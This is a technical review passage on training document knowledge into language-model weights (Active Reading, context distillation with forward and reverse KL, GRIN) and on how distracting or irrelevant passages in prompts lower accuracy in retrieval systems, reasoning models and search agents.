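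Active Reading's lead probably comes from the variety of its generated texts, though no experiment changed variety alone. Its texts shared fewer phrases with one another than those from the other methods. Its scores were still rising at 4 billion words, while scores for rewordings and question-answer pairs levelled off as the amount of text grew. Mentioning more of the answers doesn't explain the lead, because in a sample of 100 questions, all the methods' texts covered the information needed for most questions fairly early, and question-answer pairs covered the most.

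### From a few thousand articles to all of Wikipedia

The articles behind the SimpleQA questions make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles, treated the same way, recall of the original facts fell sharply. Recall was already much lower with 16 times as many articles, still less than 2% of Wikipedia. Good recall on a small collection is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a large one.

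The team repaired the damage by raising the learning rate thirtyfold, to a level typical of original training, and mixing in much more general text. In the largest test, only 2.5% of 200,000 training steps used the target articles, and the rest were split equally between other Wikipedia articles and general text. Accuracy on the target questions returned to its earlier level. Lin and colleagues don't know why general text helps a model learn specific facts. Lost general ability explains only part of the drop, because the weaker models still gave fluent and reasonable answers. When asked who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, one named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year.

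The team then generated a trillion tokens of Active Reading text from 6 million Wikipedia articles and trained WikiExpert, a model with 8 billion weights, on four passes over that text plus an equal amount of general text. Its score on the full SimpleQA set rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion weights and close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. This was still far below the 66% from the small experiment, although the question sets differ somewhat. Gains on easier questions were modest, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA.

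All the Wikipedia facts were already in the model's original training data. Reinforcing a weakly learned fact may be easier than adding one the model was never trained on, such as a fact from an internal report.

### Context distillation

A model that has a document in its prompt can usually answer questions about it. Context distillation uses that model as a teacher for a student, which is the same model without the document. A program generates questions about the document, and the teacher answers them. The student receives each question without the document, and training adjusts its weights so that its probabilities for each next token match the teacher's.

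Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers would use only the words that the teacher wrote. Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. At a word like "the", where the document makes little difference, teacher and student already agree and the loss is close to zero. Most of the training signal comes from tokens that depend on the document. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, used this loss:

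L = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(Tᵢ ‖ Sᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, and Tᵢ and Sᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It isn't symmetric, so there are two versions, each a sum over all tokens v in the vocabulary:

forward: KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) · ln( T(v) / S(v) )

reverse: KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(v) · ln( S(v) / T(v) )

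Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student assigns a low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. Both are zero when the probabilities match exactly, so in principle minimising either one makes the student match the teacher.

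They differ in how hard they push along the way. Suppose the tyre pressure can only be 2.9 or 2.4. The teacher, with the manual in its prompt, gives 2.9 a probability of 0.95, and the student gives it 0.01. Forward KL is then about 4.18 and reverse KL about 2.91. The push on the student's score for a token is the gradient of the loss:

forward: S(v) − T(v) = 0.01 − 0.95 = −0.94

reverse: S(v) · [ ln( S(v) / T(v) ) − KL(S ‖ T) ] = 0.01 × (−4.55 − 2.91) ≈ −0.07

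A negative gradient means that training raises the score. Here, forward KL raises it about 13 times as strongly as reverse KL. If the student had given 2.9 a probability of 0.0001, the ratio would be nearly 800. The reverse KL gradient contains S(v) as a factor, so it shrinks towards zero for the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probabilities, and a new fact consists largely of such tokens.

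### The key-code experiment

Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, tested training new facts into a model's weights with a document of 64 lines, each giving the code for one key. They drew the codes at random so that no model could already know them. The teacher was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with the document in its prompt. After 400 training steps, the student had to reproduce every code exactly from memory. The researchers varied the length of the codes (2 to 128 symbols) separately from the size of the alphabet (2 to 62 symbols), which determines how hard each symbol is to guess.

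The experiments compared forward with reverse KL. They also compared training on answers written by the teacher with training on answers written by the student. In the second method, known as on-policy training, the teacher's probabilities served as corrections. On-policy training is popular because a deployed model continues from its own text, including its mistakes, and this method trains it to do so. Developers usually combine it with reverse KL.

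Reverse KL did badly with both sources of text. On the easiest codes, both forward-KL versions finished learning within 100 steps, while both reverse-KL versions were still improving at step 400. Larger alphabets lowered the student's initial probability for each correct symbol. As the alphabet grew, reverse KL learned fewer and fewer codes, while forward KL still learned nearly all of them, as the gradient formula predicts.

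With forward KL, the source of the text began to matter. Cho and colleagues give the example of a student that should write ABCD but starts with X. Every later correction then applies to text that begins with X, so the student gets no practice at continuing A, AB or ABC. Training has to fix each symbol before the next can improve. If the code is made of decimal digits, an untrained student that guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the first three right before it reaches the fourth. Answers written by the teacher always have the correct beginning, so all positions can improve at once.

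The measurements fit this account. One comparison used two sets of codes that were almost equally improbable under the untrained model, but the codes in one set were 23 tokens long and those in the other were 64. On-policy training with forward KL learned the shorter codes and failed on the longer ones, while training on the teacher's answers worked well on both. On-policy training recovered when the codes stayed at 64 tokens but used symbols that were easier to guess.

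Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, found the same pattern with invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour". They trained on answers of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens together. With on-policy training, the 4-token answers improved first and the others followed in order of length, with the 32-token answers still behind when training ended. Training on the teacher's answers taught all four lengths quickly. In a separate test on mathematics problems, on-policy training did better when the student could already solve a problem more than 60% of the time. Practising on its own output seems to suit a model that is improving an existing skill, not one that is learning an unknown fact.

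These experiments isolate the mechanism, but they don't show how often it matters in practice. The first-symbol problem would hardly affect a tyre pressure, because it is only a few tokens long. It would have more effect on a part number or a ten-step repair procedure.

### Results on real research papers

Cho and colleagues used these findings to build a method that intervenes only where the document matters. At each token it computes the forward KL, written κ, and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

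g = 1 − e^(−κ/τ)

The setting τ controls how readily generation switches to the teacher. When g is near 1, the next token comes from the teacher's probabilities and the loss is forward KL. When g is near 0, the token comes from the student's probabilities and the loss is reverse KL. At values in between, the probabilities and the loss are both mixtures. With τ = 0.3, g is almost exactly 1 for the tyre pressure above (κ = 4.18) and about 0.03 for a word on which the two models nearly agree (κ = 0.01).

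They tested it on 20 papers from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language technology, and on 20 biomedical articles. For each document, a large Qwen model wrote questions, and the model under test answered them with the document in its prompt. This produced 616 to 1,286 training pairs per document. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote about 100 test questions per document. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (how much of the answer matches the reference) with recall (how much of the reference is in the answer) and has a maximum of 1.

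| Method (QASPER, F1) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.148 | 0.157 |
| On-policy, reverse KL | 0.390 | 0.302 |
| Teacher's answers, forward KL | 0.442 | 0.409 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.485 | 0.373 |
| Fresh teacher answers at every step, forward KL | 0.515 | 0.430 |
| Adaptive-policy distillation | 0.558 | 0.442 |
| No training, paper in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.701 |

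For Llama, the best training method, the adaptive one, closed about two thirds of the gap between the untrained model and the model with the paper in its prompt. Supervised fine-tuning closed a little over half. Much of the difference between the two methods is that the supervised model used more words to give about as much of the right content. Its recall was 0.622, not significantly different from the adaptive method's 0.636, but its precision was 0.475 against 0.574.

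The new method's results are weaker on questions written by people, though QASPER supplied only 62 usable ones for these papers. Llama scored 0.240 untrained, 0.471 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.453 after adaptive distillation and 0.494 with the paper in its prompt. With so few questions, most differences between training methods were not significant. The ranking in the table therefore depends on test questions written by one model and training questions written by another from the same papers.

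### Collections of documents

Cho and colleagues trained a separate model for every document, and the QASPER papers were at most about 9,000 tokens long. Their results are weak evidence of how well training would work for a company with hundreds of documents, especially since both Zhao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added facts.

Kujanpää and colleagues did train on whole collections. They used four sets of about 200 passages each, from Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Each set held between 252,000 and 368,000 tokens, somewhat more than the BMW manuals in the study by Sturm and colleagues. They trained the models on roughly 30,000 machine-written questions per collection. With Llama 3 (8 billion weights), the average closed-book accuracy over the four sets was 80.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 88.4% after distillation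 with forward KL. Without this training, the model scored 89.2% when given seven retrieved passages. Combining distillation with retrieval improved on retrieval alone in three of the four sets, by at most about two points.

This is one of the few results in which knowledge in the weights came close to retrieval. It required a great deal of practice material and a very large LoRA adapter, with a rank of 1,024. At that rank, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has half as many numbers to train as the matrix has. Accuracy rose with every increase in rank, so the small adapters that work for skills do hold less of a document collection. Kujanpää and colleagues also found that data from a 70-billion-weight model didn't make the 8-billion one learn more, probably because the larger model's different style of answering interfered with learning. In Lin and colleagues' tests of Active Reading,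 the smaller model even learned more from its own texts (66.3%) than from the larger model's (62.3%).

*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ensured that the facts were new by using Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model originally trained only on English text published before 1931, as the student. Before any further training, Talkie scored 39.1% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about people and events from the 1930s to the 2020s. AI agents then competed to write the best training data from Wikipedia summaries for a fixed distillation procedure that used forward KL. Data selected by human-designed rules raised the score to 48.4%, while data from the best agent, which ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi-3, raised it to an average of 60.6% over three runs. In that agent's best run, the score rose from 58.9% to 61.5% when the agent replaced ten question-answer pairs per source with five pairs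 and their rewordings. The agents received the score on these same questions after every attempt and kept their best result, so part of the gain may not carry over to other facts.

Another approach is to give each document its own small adapter and load the right one for each question. In *RoDeL*, Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained the two roles of context distillation separately. One adapter, the teacher, learns to write good practice answers, and another, the student, learns to answer from the resulting memory. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, and the teacher's reward depends on how well the student answers afterwards. Using Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights and 270 training documents, they raised average F1 on eight kinds of unfamiliar documents from 30.1 to 47.2 out of 100.

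This handles collections of up to 1.37 million tokens, but an embedding model again has to search for the right document's adapter. On QASPER it found the right one for only 32.2% of questions, and the score of one version of the system fell from 41.3 with the correct adapter to 24.1 with the retrieved one. On average across the eight unfamiliar sets, the system scored 44.4, against 39.0 for the untrained model with the retrieved document in its prompt. That baseline looks weak, however, because on TriviaQA the untrained model scored slightly lower with the correct document (47.6) than without any document (48.2). Every answer, including the model's reasoning, had to fit within 1,024 tokens. Only the trained models had practised staying within this limit, which may account for part of the system's lead.

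### Reinforcement learning for new facts

Reinforcement learning gives the model no text to imitate, so in principle it should favour usable knowledge over memorised wording. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. When the model doesn't know a fact, all its sampled answers are wrong and score about the same, so it learns nothing.

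Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, solved this by adding the right answer to each group. Their method, GRIN, starts with supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs from single sentences. The model then writes broader questions and answers from whole documents and trains on them with reinforcement learning. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and the loss pushes the model towards the inserted answer in proportion to that answer's advantage.

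The inserted answer helps less as more of the model's own samples become correct. Suppose a wrong answer gets 0.5 points for correct formatting and a right one gets 2. With eight wrong samples and the inserted answer, the average of all nine answers is 0.67, so the inserted answer has an advantage of 1.33. Once seven of the eight samples are right, the average is 1.83 and the advantage falls to 0.17. Earlier methods for mixing in outside answers scaled the update toward each answer by the model's own probability of giving it. That probability is close to zero for an unknown fact, so these methods have the same weakness as reverse KL.

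Hou and colleagues tested the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 776 documents containing facts it didn't know, and on 252 Wikipedia-style pages in which they had replaced real facts with invented ones. The last column gives the share of questions about the altered pages for which at least one of five sampled answers contained the real fact.

| Method (% correct) | New facts: one fact | New facts: several facts | New facts: inference | New facts: average | Altered facts: average | Old fact returns |
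|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 89.9 |
| Best supervised method | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.3 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| GRIN with ordinary GRPO | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 14.2 | 24.9 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 35.1 | 43.7 | 24.1 |
| Retrieval, three passages | 69.5 | 11.3 | 39.3 | 40.0 | 38.6 | 8.9 |
| Source page in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 2.5 |

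Supervised training did as well as GRIN on single facts but much worse on questions that required using those facts, such as working out someone's age in a given year. Two controls suggest that the training method caused the difference. Supervised training on GRIN's practice questions reached only 14.1% on new facts, and training the supervised baselines for up to 50 passes also didn't close the gap on the altered facts.

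Retrieval remained ahead on the new facts overall and was less likely to bring back an old belief. GRIN's advantage over retrieval was largest on questions that combine two to four facts, sometimes from different pages, which three retrieved passages often can't cover. Better search could change that result. With a different model, Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights), GRIN's lead over the best supervised method on the altered facts shrank from 19 points to 3.

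### Invented answers and one-way facts

Fine-tuning a model on new facts may make it hallucinate more, meaning it more often makes fluent statements that are false. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gekhman and others that reported this link. One plausible reason is that such examples train the model to give definite answers even when its weights don't support them. Tests of injected knowledge often can't detect this because they include only answerable questions. Cho and colleagues, for example, deliberately left out QASPER's unanswerable questions because those measure abstention rather than memory.

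With Llama on QASPER, several of the models that Cho and colleagues trained gave the same answer to many different questions. In the worst case, 105 of 106 answers were "yes". These repeated answers occurred with several training methods, including an early setting of the adaptive method, but not with the setting they finally chose.

A model may also learn a fact in only one direction, which is called the reversal curse. A model that has learned the code for every key may be unable to name the key for a given code, because training only raised the probability of each code following its key. With the document in the prompt, the model can look up either from the other. The key-code experiment tested only recall of codes from keys, so it can't show whether distillation has this weakness. A program that writes training questions can include reversed ones, but only if its instructions call for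 them.

### Forgetting

Learning even one document can damage unrelated abilities. Cho and colleagues gave their trained models six general tests, including instruction following, mathematics and programming. Llama's average fell from 0.517 to between 0.381 and 0.444, depending on the method and the dataset. Qwen3's fell less, from 0.691 to between 0.658 and 0.679, so the choice of model mattered more than the training method. The adaptive method, which had learned the papers best, lowered Llama's average more than supervised fine-tuning did (to 0.415 against 0.444 for the QASPER models). Most of that difference came from instruction following.

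Kujanpää and colleagues found the opposite order on a general knowledge test, where Llama 3 scored 38.3% before training, 34.0% after distillation and 31.9% after supervised fine-tuning. They then filled half of each training batch with ordinary instructions unrelated to the documents, and added a loss term that penalized any change in the model's responses to them. These changes brought the general score back to 37.2% and lowered accuracy on the new facts by less than one point. With more training questions, the general score reached 37.9% and accuracy on the new facts rose to about 90%.

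Distillation hardly reduced Talkie's knowledge of older facts. Its average score on facts from before 1931 was 47.8% before distillation and between 47.2% and 50.4% afterward, depending on which agent's data was used. The test covers only factual knowledge, so it would not show a loss of mathematical or programming ability.

*MIXSD* (2026) introduces mixed self-distillation, which tries to prevent forgetting by changing the training text. Its premise is that a training answer in an unfamiliar style forces large changes to the weights, even when the fact itself is simple. The model therefore writes its own training answers, one token at a time. With probability 1 − λ, the next token comes from the model with the new fact in its prompt, and with probability λ, it comes from the same model without the fact. The model is then trained on this text with ordinary next-word prediction. A higher λ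 keeps the text closer to what the model would have written without the fact, but dilutes the fact.

The researchers tested this on question-answer pairs about an invented world of people, places and organisations. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights averaged 72.2% on five general tests before training. Supervised fine-tuning taught it all the facts but cut that average to 46.1%. With λ = 0.5, it learned 97% of the facts and averaged 72.4%. With λ = 0.7, it learned only 73% of them. The general average of the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, fell further, from 56.5% to 14.3% after supervised fine-tuning and to 40.3% with λ = 0.5. The recall figures come from the training facts themselves, so they show that the model memorised those facts but not that it can apply them to new questions.

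The same study tested whether the models could still use facts in a prompt. Each prompt contained the relevant statements and 50 other facts about the same people or places. Before training, the smallest model answered every question correctly. After supervised fine-tuning on facts from the same invented world, it answered 9% correctly, and with λ = 0.5 it answered 79% correctly. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the largest model's score from 98% to 77% but raised the middle one's from 84% to 96%. Losing this ability may matter more than a lower mathematics score to a developer who wants to combine fine-tuning with retrieval, because a model that can't pick the right statement out of similar ones gains little from a search.

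## Experiments that add irrelevant documents to the prompt

The *MIXSD* experiment placed 50 unneeded facts beside the ones that a question required, and some of its fine-tuned models could no longer pick out the right statement. Other researchers have run similar tests on ordinary models. They keep the question and the gold document fixed, add other text to the prompt, and measure how the score changes. Because only the added text differs, it must be the cause of any drop larger than the usual variation between runs.

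In an early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's age now (24). The researchers added a sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. An OpenAI model of the time, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an added sentence. Sentences on the problem's own topic reduced accuracy more than off-topic ones. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information recovered some of the lost accuracy.

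Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated mathematics problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that the distractors led newer models to choose wrong steps and make arithmetic mistakes. School problems are a harsh test, though, because nearly every sentence in one normally matters. A prompt built from search results can include a warning that some passages may be useless.

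### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Some irrelevant passages do far more damage than others, and the distracting effect that Amiraz and colleagues defined puts a number on the difference. Their prompt told the model to abstain by writing "NO-RESPONSE", so for a question q and an irrelevant passage p the score is

DE(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

For the question about tyre pressure, the passage on pairing a phone would probably score close to 0, and the one giving 2.4 bar for a lightly loaded car would probably score much higher. The test takes little compute because a program can read the probability without having the model write anything.

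The score is equally high whether a model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory or repeats an error from the passage. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to compare passages for the same question, because the model's memory affects those passages' scores about equally.

They collected passages from ordinary search results, with and without a reranker, and had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others. A separate model removed any passage that stated or implied the right answer. Among the passages Claude wrote, those that discussed a related topic were the least distracting, and those that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer that it was uncertain were the most distracting. Search followed by reranking produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method, but for about 48% of the questions another method produced a more distracting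 one.

One of their questions asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage explains that Willie Nelson wrote it for *Honeysuckle Rose*. The team added a passage describing a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages in its prompt, Falcon-3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". When the team replaced the added passage with one about other Nelson songs in other films, the model answered correctly.

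Amiraz and colleagues measured how much distracting passages harm a model's answers across many questions from Natural Questions. They put one passage beside the gold passage, either a strongly distracting one (scored above 0.8 for that model) or a weakly distracting one (below 0.2). They tried both orders and averaged the results.

| Model (% correct) | Gold passage only | With a weakly distracting passage | With a strongly distracting passage |
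|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Falcon 3, 3 billion | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Falcon 3, 7 billion | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |

A strongly distracting passage lowered every model's score by about 6 to 11 points, including the largest model's. The team chose passages that had already misled the model when shown alone, so these are losses in bad cases. The table doesn't show how often a real search returns such a passage.

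Amiraz and colleagues ranked passages by distracting effect and found that the rankings from different models agreed closely. They conclude that whether a passage is distracting depends largely on the passage itself. The size of the effect still depends on the model. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scored 0.97 to 1.00 for the three smallest models, 0.31 to 0.44 for those with 7 or 8 billion weights, and 0.04 for Llama 3.3. A developer could therefore use a small model to find distracting passages, but would overestimate how much they distract a large one. The team also used strongly distracting passages to train models, with some success.

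### Length or resemblance

Adding documents makes the prompt longer, and models often do worse on longer prompts regardless of what the text is about. If accuracy falls after a search returns ten passages, a developer needs to know whether to retrieve less text or different text.

In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes using 270 human-written questions about 85 long documents. Each model answered each question five times: with the source document alone, with two or four distractors added, and with two or four random documents added. The distractors were real documents of 10 to 40 pages on the same subject as the source. The team used Claude models and then a manual review to reject documents that might contain the answer. The random documents were distractors from other questions, so they were similar in length and origin. Another model, GPT-5.4 nano,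 graded the answers.

| Documents in the prompt (share correct) | gpt-5-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document alone | 0.763 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Source and two distractors | 0.737 | 0.711 | 0.733 |
| Source and two random documents | 0.767 | 0.722 | 0.726 |
| Source and four distractors | 0.707 | 0.726 | 0.682 |
| Source and four random documents | 0.748 | 0.711 | 0.707 |

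The distractors' resemblance to useful documents harmed gpt-5-mini's accuracy more than prompt length did. Adding four random documents more than tripled the median prompt length, from about 116,000 characters to 362,000, but the model answered only four fewer of 270 questions correctly. With four distractors, it answered 15 fewer correctly. The difference between distractors and random documents was statistically significant when the two prompt sizes were combined (p = 0.016).

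The evidence for the other two models is weaker. Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly declined, and with four documents it scored slightly higher with distractors than with random text. Grok 4.3 fell clearly from its baseline with four distractors (p = 0.026), but its scores with distractors and with random documents differed by only 2.5 points. Luo and colleagues ran each combination once, so a difference of a few questions could be chance. With four documents, the median prompt was also about 21,000 characters longer with distractors than with random documents, which could explain a little of gpt-5-mini's gap.

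An earlier experiment found no link between resemblance and harm. Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, gave Mistral 7B five gold documents per question, then added five others from different places in the search ranking. With the gold documents alone, its answers contained 50.7% of the expected short answers. Adding documents ranked about fifth to tenth by similarity lowered this to 49.9%, and adding those ranked about 95th to 100th lowered it to 49.2%. Each figure has a margin of about two points either way, so the order means little. The team also sampled documents from ten similarity bands covering the whole collection. Every band lowered correctness and there was no consistent trend from near to far. (They were partly testing a claim that random documents improve answers, which these results didn't support.)

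These results conflict less with the others than they appear to, because Leto and colleagues sorted documents by the search program's similarity score, whereas Amiraz and colleagues sorted them by their effect on the model. The passage about Willie Nelson's other songs closely resembles the question but had almost no effect, except on Falcon-3-3B. The effect seems to depend on whether a passage contains something that could pass for an answer, and similarity only roughly predicts this. Leto and colleagues' design probably also reduced any effect. Five gold documents gave the model several chances to find the answer, and some of the nearest neighbours outside the gold set may have contained it as well. The scoring counted expected answers that appeared anywhere in the output, so including a wrong answer beside the right one did not lower the score.

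Irrelevant documents may reduce citation quality even when correctness falls only slightly. Leto and colleagues also asked Mistral to cite a document for each statement. The share of statements with adequate support fell from 65.2% with gold documents alone to 59.5% when near neighbours were added and 58.7% when distant ones were added.

In their tests with ordinary search, which can miss the gold documents, Mistral 7B did best on the same questions with ten retrieved passages, at 38.7%. With 100 passages, the search found 69% of the gold documents instead of 39%, but the score dropped to 32.8%. Mistral 7B is a small model from a time when models had much more trouble with long prompts. The *MUDDLE* results suggest that newer models can handle a lot of unrelated text with little loss on average.

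### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it room to check whether a passage is useful. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects the model from irrelevant text. It used 11 existing benchmarks covering question answering with retrieved documents, reasoning, tool use, and "alignment" tests such as one for social bias. Each model did every task four times: unchanged, with a random document added, with an unrelated chat history added, and with a distractor that a language model had written for that task. A filter removed distractors that might have helped.

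| Average score over 11 benchmarks | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking version) | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking version) | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
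| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

These losses are much larger than those in the previous experiments, and even random text lowered scores. But the averages exaggerate some of the losses. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which is 11 / Σ(1/sᵢ) for scores s₁ to s₁₁, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. The paper's headline drop of about 80% is for the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Most of that drop comes from one benchmark, a simulated retail service task, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary mean, the model's average would have fallen from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

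The losses also varied widely between benchmarks. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require facts from several documents, distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0 to 72.4. On SealQA, another retrieval benchmark, Gemini's score fell only from 65.6 to 64.0, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 60.4 to 37.6. Because the effect of distractors depends on both the model and the task, a single "robustness" score for a model is hard to interpret. All seven models date from 2025.

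Lee and colleagues go further and argue that random text with no harmful content can undermine a model's alignment. Their evidence is the social bias test, where purpose-written distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, which supports a much milder claim.

The extra reasoning did not protect the models' accuracy. When the team grouped distractors by their similarity to the question, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as similarity rose. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models apparently used the extra steps on text that looked relevant. This is a correlation across questions and distractors of different kinds, so it doesn't establish that making a model reason less would help.

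### Stable averages and changing answers

An average can hide the effect of irrelevant text if the text makes some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested for this by putting meaningless text before exam and trivia questions. They made ten different texts of 10,000 tokens each from pseudo-words of three to eight random letters. The content of these texts could neither help nor mislead the models, and the prompts contained no gold document, so the models had to answer from their weights.

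The team sampled 20 answers to each question without added text and 20 with it, two for each of the ten texts. For question i, the change Δᵢ is the share of correct answers with the text minus the share without. They then computed two measures besides the average of Δᵢ:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = − (average of Δᵢ over the 10% of questions that got worse by the most)

If added text lowers accuracy on one question from 80% to 30% and raises it on another from 30% to 80%, the average change is zero, but the instability is 50 points. Some change appears between repeated samples even when the prompt is the same, so Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by comparing answers sampled without added text with one another, and subtracted it.

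| Question set | Model | Correct without added text (%) | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
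| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |

GPT-5.4's accuracy on the exam questions fell by only 2.1 points on average, but it fell by about 26 points on the worst-affected tenth. Accuracy on most questions hardly changed, and the tenth that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together accounted for 88% of the total change. Other models' scores changed more. Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained an average of 8.5 points on GPQA after reading nonsense.

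The affected questions differed between models, and on MMLU-Pro the correlation between models in which questions changed was 0.00. Amiraz and colleagues found the opposite for distractors, which misled different models in similar ways. Both findings make sense if a distractor misleads through its content, which every model reads alike, while meaningless text only disturbs a calculation that was already unstable. Questions on which a model was already inconsistent did tend to change more, but the relationship was modest when inconsistency and change were measured on separate samples. Inconsistency did not predict whether the answer would get better or worse.

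Even ten tokens of nonsense shifted some answers. GPT-5.5's worst-tail losses stopped growing at about 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. The team also tested more natural text, including random web pages and earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark, and found instability with each kind.

The main tests turned reasoning off or down to the lowest available setting. A low level of reasoning removed most of the instability in GPT-5.4, and more reasoning did not steadily improve the worst cases. Lee and colleagues had found that reasoning got longer and accuracy fell as distractors looked more like the question. Reasoning may help more against nonsense than against such distractors because nonsense contains nothing to reason about.

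A developer who measures only a retrieval system's average accuracy could miss these changes. Random documents barely changed gpt-5-mini's score in the *MUDDLE* test, but one run per question is too few to tell how many individual answers they altered. The size of the problem when the prompt contains a gold document is also unknown, since Zhang and colleagues didn't include one. Answers would probably vary less when a model copies "2.9 bar" from a manual than when it works out an exam answer.

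### Distraction in search agents

In every experiment so far, the researchers chose the text, but a search agent can search again if a result is useless. Lee and colleagues gave their reasoning models tools such as a retriever and a calculator in a multi-step agent program. The agents scored higher than the models alone on clean tasks, but lower in all three settings with added text. The team attributes the lower scores to agents trusting what their tools return and carrying mistaken partial conclusions into later steps.

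In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested how agents behave when search returns poor results. They replaced the search tool with a language model that wrote one document for each query, so they could control how many documents were irrelevant. Each irrelevant document was coherent and accurate but answered a different question. Twelve systems answered 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, with up to 100 tool calls per question.

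When every document was irrelevant, all the systems gave far fewer right answers, but they failed in different ways. The wrong-answer rate of Search-R1, an open model with 7 billion weights, rose from 19.5% to 79.2%, and it almost never reported that it had found nothing. SpiqaDR, with 3 billion weights, abstained on 38.0% of questions, up from 8.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini mostly abstained at low reasoning effort. At high effort they tended to keep searching until they ran out of calls, which uses more resources but is still safer for a user than a confident wrong answer.

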